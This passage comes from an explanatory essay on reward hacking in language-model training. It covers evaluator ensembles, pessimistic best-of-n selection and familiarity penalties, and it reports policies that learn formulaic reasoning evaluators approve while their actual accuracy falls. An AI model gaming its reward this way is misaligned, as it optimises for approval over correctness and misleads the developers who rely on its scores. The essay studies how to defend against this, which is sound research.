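Using evaluators from different model families may not be enough either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, the reward came from four evaluators built on Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral models. Accuracy on school mathematics still rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing, because the policy learned to produce formulaic reasoning that most of the evaluators approved. However, the reward was an average of the evaluators' scores, and a more cautious way of combining them might have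 delayed the decline.

Ensembles narrow the modelling gap where their members' errors differ, but they don't narrow the judgement gap, because five reward models trained on the same hurried labels will all learn to give answer A the higher score.

### Marking down unfamiliar answers

Pessimistic scoring assumes the worst about answers on which the reward model may be unreliable. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, do this by changing how much a high score counts. They replace the exponential reweighting rule with a straight line:

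new probability = old probability × max(0, score − t) / c

The developer chooses c, and t is whatever threshold makes the probabilities add up to one. In the three-answer example, where rare authoritative errors have the highest score, the exponential rule never gets accuracy above 62.5 per cent, while the straight-line rule reaches 83 per cent at c = 0.6. But if c is 0.05 or less, only the authoritative errors remain. The best value of c depends on the size of the reward model's errors, which developers may not know.

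Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n can do more and more damage as n grows, whereas their method, pessimistic selection, will not fall below a guaranteed level however many draws are made. They tested both methods with 8,192 draws on questions with known answers. With the smallest reward model, best-of-n lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 5.6 per cent, while pessimistic selection raised it by 0.9 per cent. With the largest, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1 per cent and pessimistic selection by 12.4 per cent. On a set of mathematics and chemistry questions, the gains were 16.2 per cent for best-of-n and 21.1 per cent for pessimistic selection, but the margins of error were too wide to show which was better. The comparison also favours pessimistic selection, because the researchers used the best value of c but did not look for the best n.

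They also prove a limit that applies to every method of selection. Suppose one in a thousand of the policy's answers is correct, and a reward model predicts correctness on a scale from 0 to 1. It could score every correct answer as 0 and still have a mean squared error of only 0.001, because it would be wrong about so few answers. In the worst case, a reward model with that average error reduces accuracy by at least 25 percentage points, however the developer uses its scores. If one answer in twenty is correct, the corresponding figure is 3.5 points. Difficult research questions are likely to be closer to the first case.

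Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider the straight-line rule too conservative because it can block better answers that are only slightly unusual. They instead train a small network, without labels, to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. They use the network's prediction error on each answer to estimate how unfamiliar that answer is. The selection score is the reward minus a multiple of this error. The table gives the accuracy of the answer selected from 512 draws.

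| Test | Reward alone | Reward and familiarity | Familiarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (contest mathematics) | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model gave the best results, so using its scores made the results worse. The familiarity network was trained only on answers to school mathematics problems, which makes its success on the other tests surprising.

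In one published example, a problem says that Raymond does half as much laundry as Sarah. The solution that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was long and orderly, but it halved the much smaller load of a third person, David, instead of Sarah's. The familiarity penalty moved it down to 996th. Yu and colleagues think this was probably because the solution ignored the required answer format. If so, the network was detecting the format rather than the mistake, and a solution with the same mistake in the right format might have stayed first.

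Pessimism addresses the part of the modelling gap that comes from unusual answers. The penalty will not catch a wrong answer that policies often write and labellers often approve, because that answer is familiar and highly scored.

### What pessimism may cost in science

A correct new result is also unlike the training data. Neither study used questions whose answers were new to science, so the drawback described here is an inference.

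Yu and colleagues put familiarity and reward on the same scale, and the best mix on GSM8K gave familiarity a weight of 0.8 and reward a weight of 0.2. With those weights, an answer one standard deviation less familiar than its rival needs a reward four standard deviations higher to win. In 1980, the claim that a bacterium causes most stomach ulcers would probably have had a low reward, and a penalty for unfamiliarity would have lowered its score further.

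The harm may be smaller than this suggests. If the measure responds mostly to format, a new idea in conventional prose could pass as familiar. Most scientific questions also have conventional answers, and preferring the familiar is usually right for those. The danger is greatest when developers want new hypotheses, because the penalty does not distinguish discoveries from exploits.

Developers could send unfamiliar answers to experts to check instead of rejecting them. Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving tried something similar in 2022, using disagreement within an ensemble of reward models to choose what to label. Their results were negative, which they thought might be because the models shared their pretraining.

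### Better judgements

To close the judgement gap, developers have to change what the labels record. Giving experts more time is the simplest change, but it helps only if the evidence is available to them. In the reading experiment, the passage contained the answer, so a longer time limit would probably have reduced errors. But rereading could not have told the researchers who compared untested AI research ideas how the experiments would turn out.

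The clearest evidence that access to sources helps comes from a reward model, not human labellers. When critics repeated the reading experiment, accuracy improved only if the models had the full passage. Human labellers presumably need the sources just as much, as well as tools for using them quickly, such as a search for quotations or a program that reruns an analysis. A critic that points out possible errors is another such tool, and one has been tested in debate training with a model as the judge.

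Correctness labels are most useful if developers keep them separate from preference labels. Suppose seven in ten hurried labellers prefer answer A, while experts who redo the algebra always prefer answer B. If all the labels go into one dataset, the reward model will favour A until at least 29 per cent of the labels come from experts. If the labels are kept separate, developers can use far fewer expert labels to train a model of correctness or to measure how often the preference labels are wrong.

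*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* gives some idea of how few true answers might be enough. Showing the evaluator the true answer for 10 per cent of prompts kept accuracy stable through long training, and with 1 per cent, it declined only slightly. For a project with 30,000 prompts, 1 per cent is 300 questions, or 600 hours of expert time at two hours each. But the experiment used school mathematics with whole-number answers, and the policy was its own evaluator. The share needed could be much larger for questions that call for an explanation.

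If the same person labels both correctness and preference, the two labels may not be independent, since crowdworkers' overall impression of a reply can affect how they judge its facts. It may be better for one group to check the reasoning with the formatting removed, and for another to choose among the answers that pass. An answer must then be correct to earn any reward, so good presentation cannot make up for a sign error.

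A reward model trained on these correctness labels would still have a modelling gap, like the classifier that selected Zephyr's solutions. Even with perfect labels, developers would therefore still need to limit optimisation and collect new labels as the policy changes.
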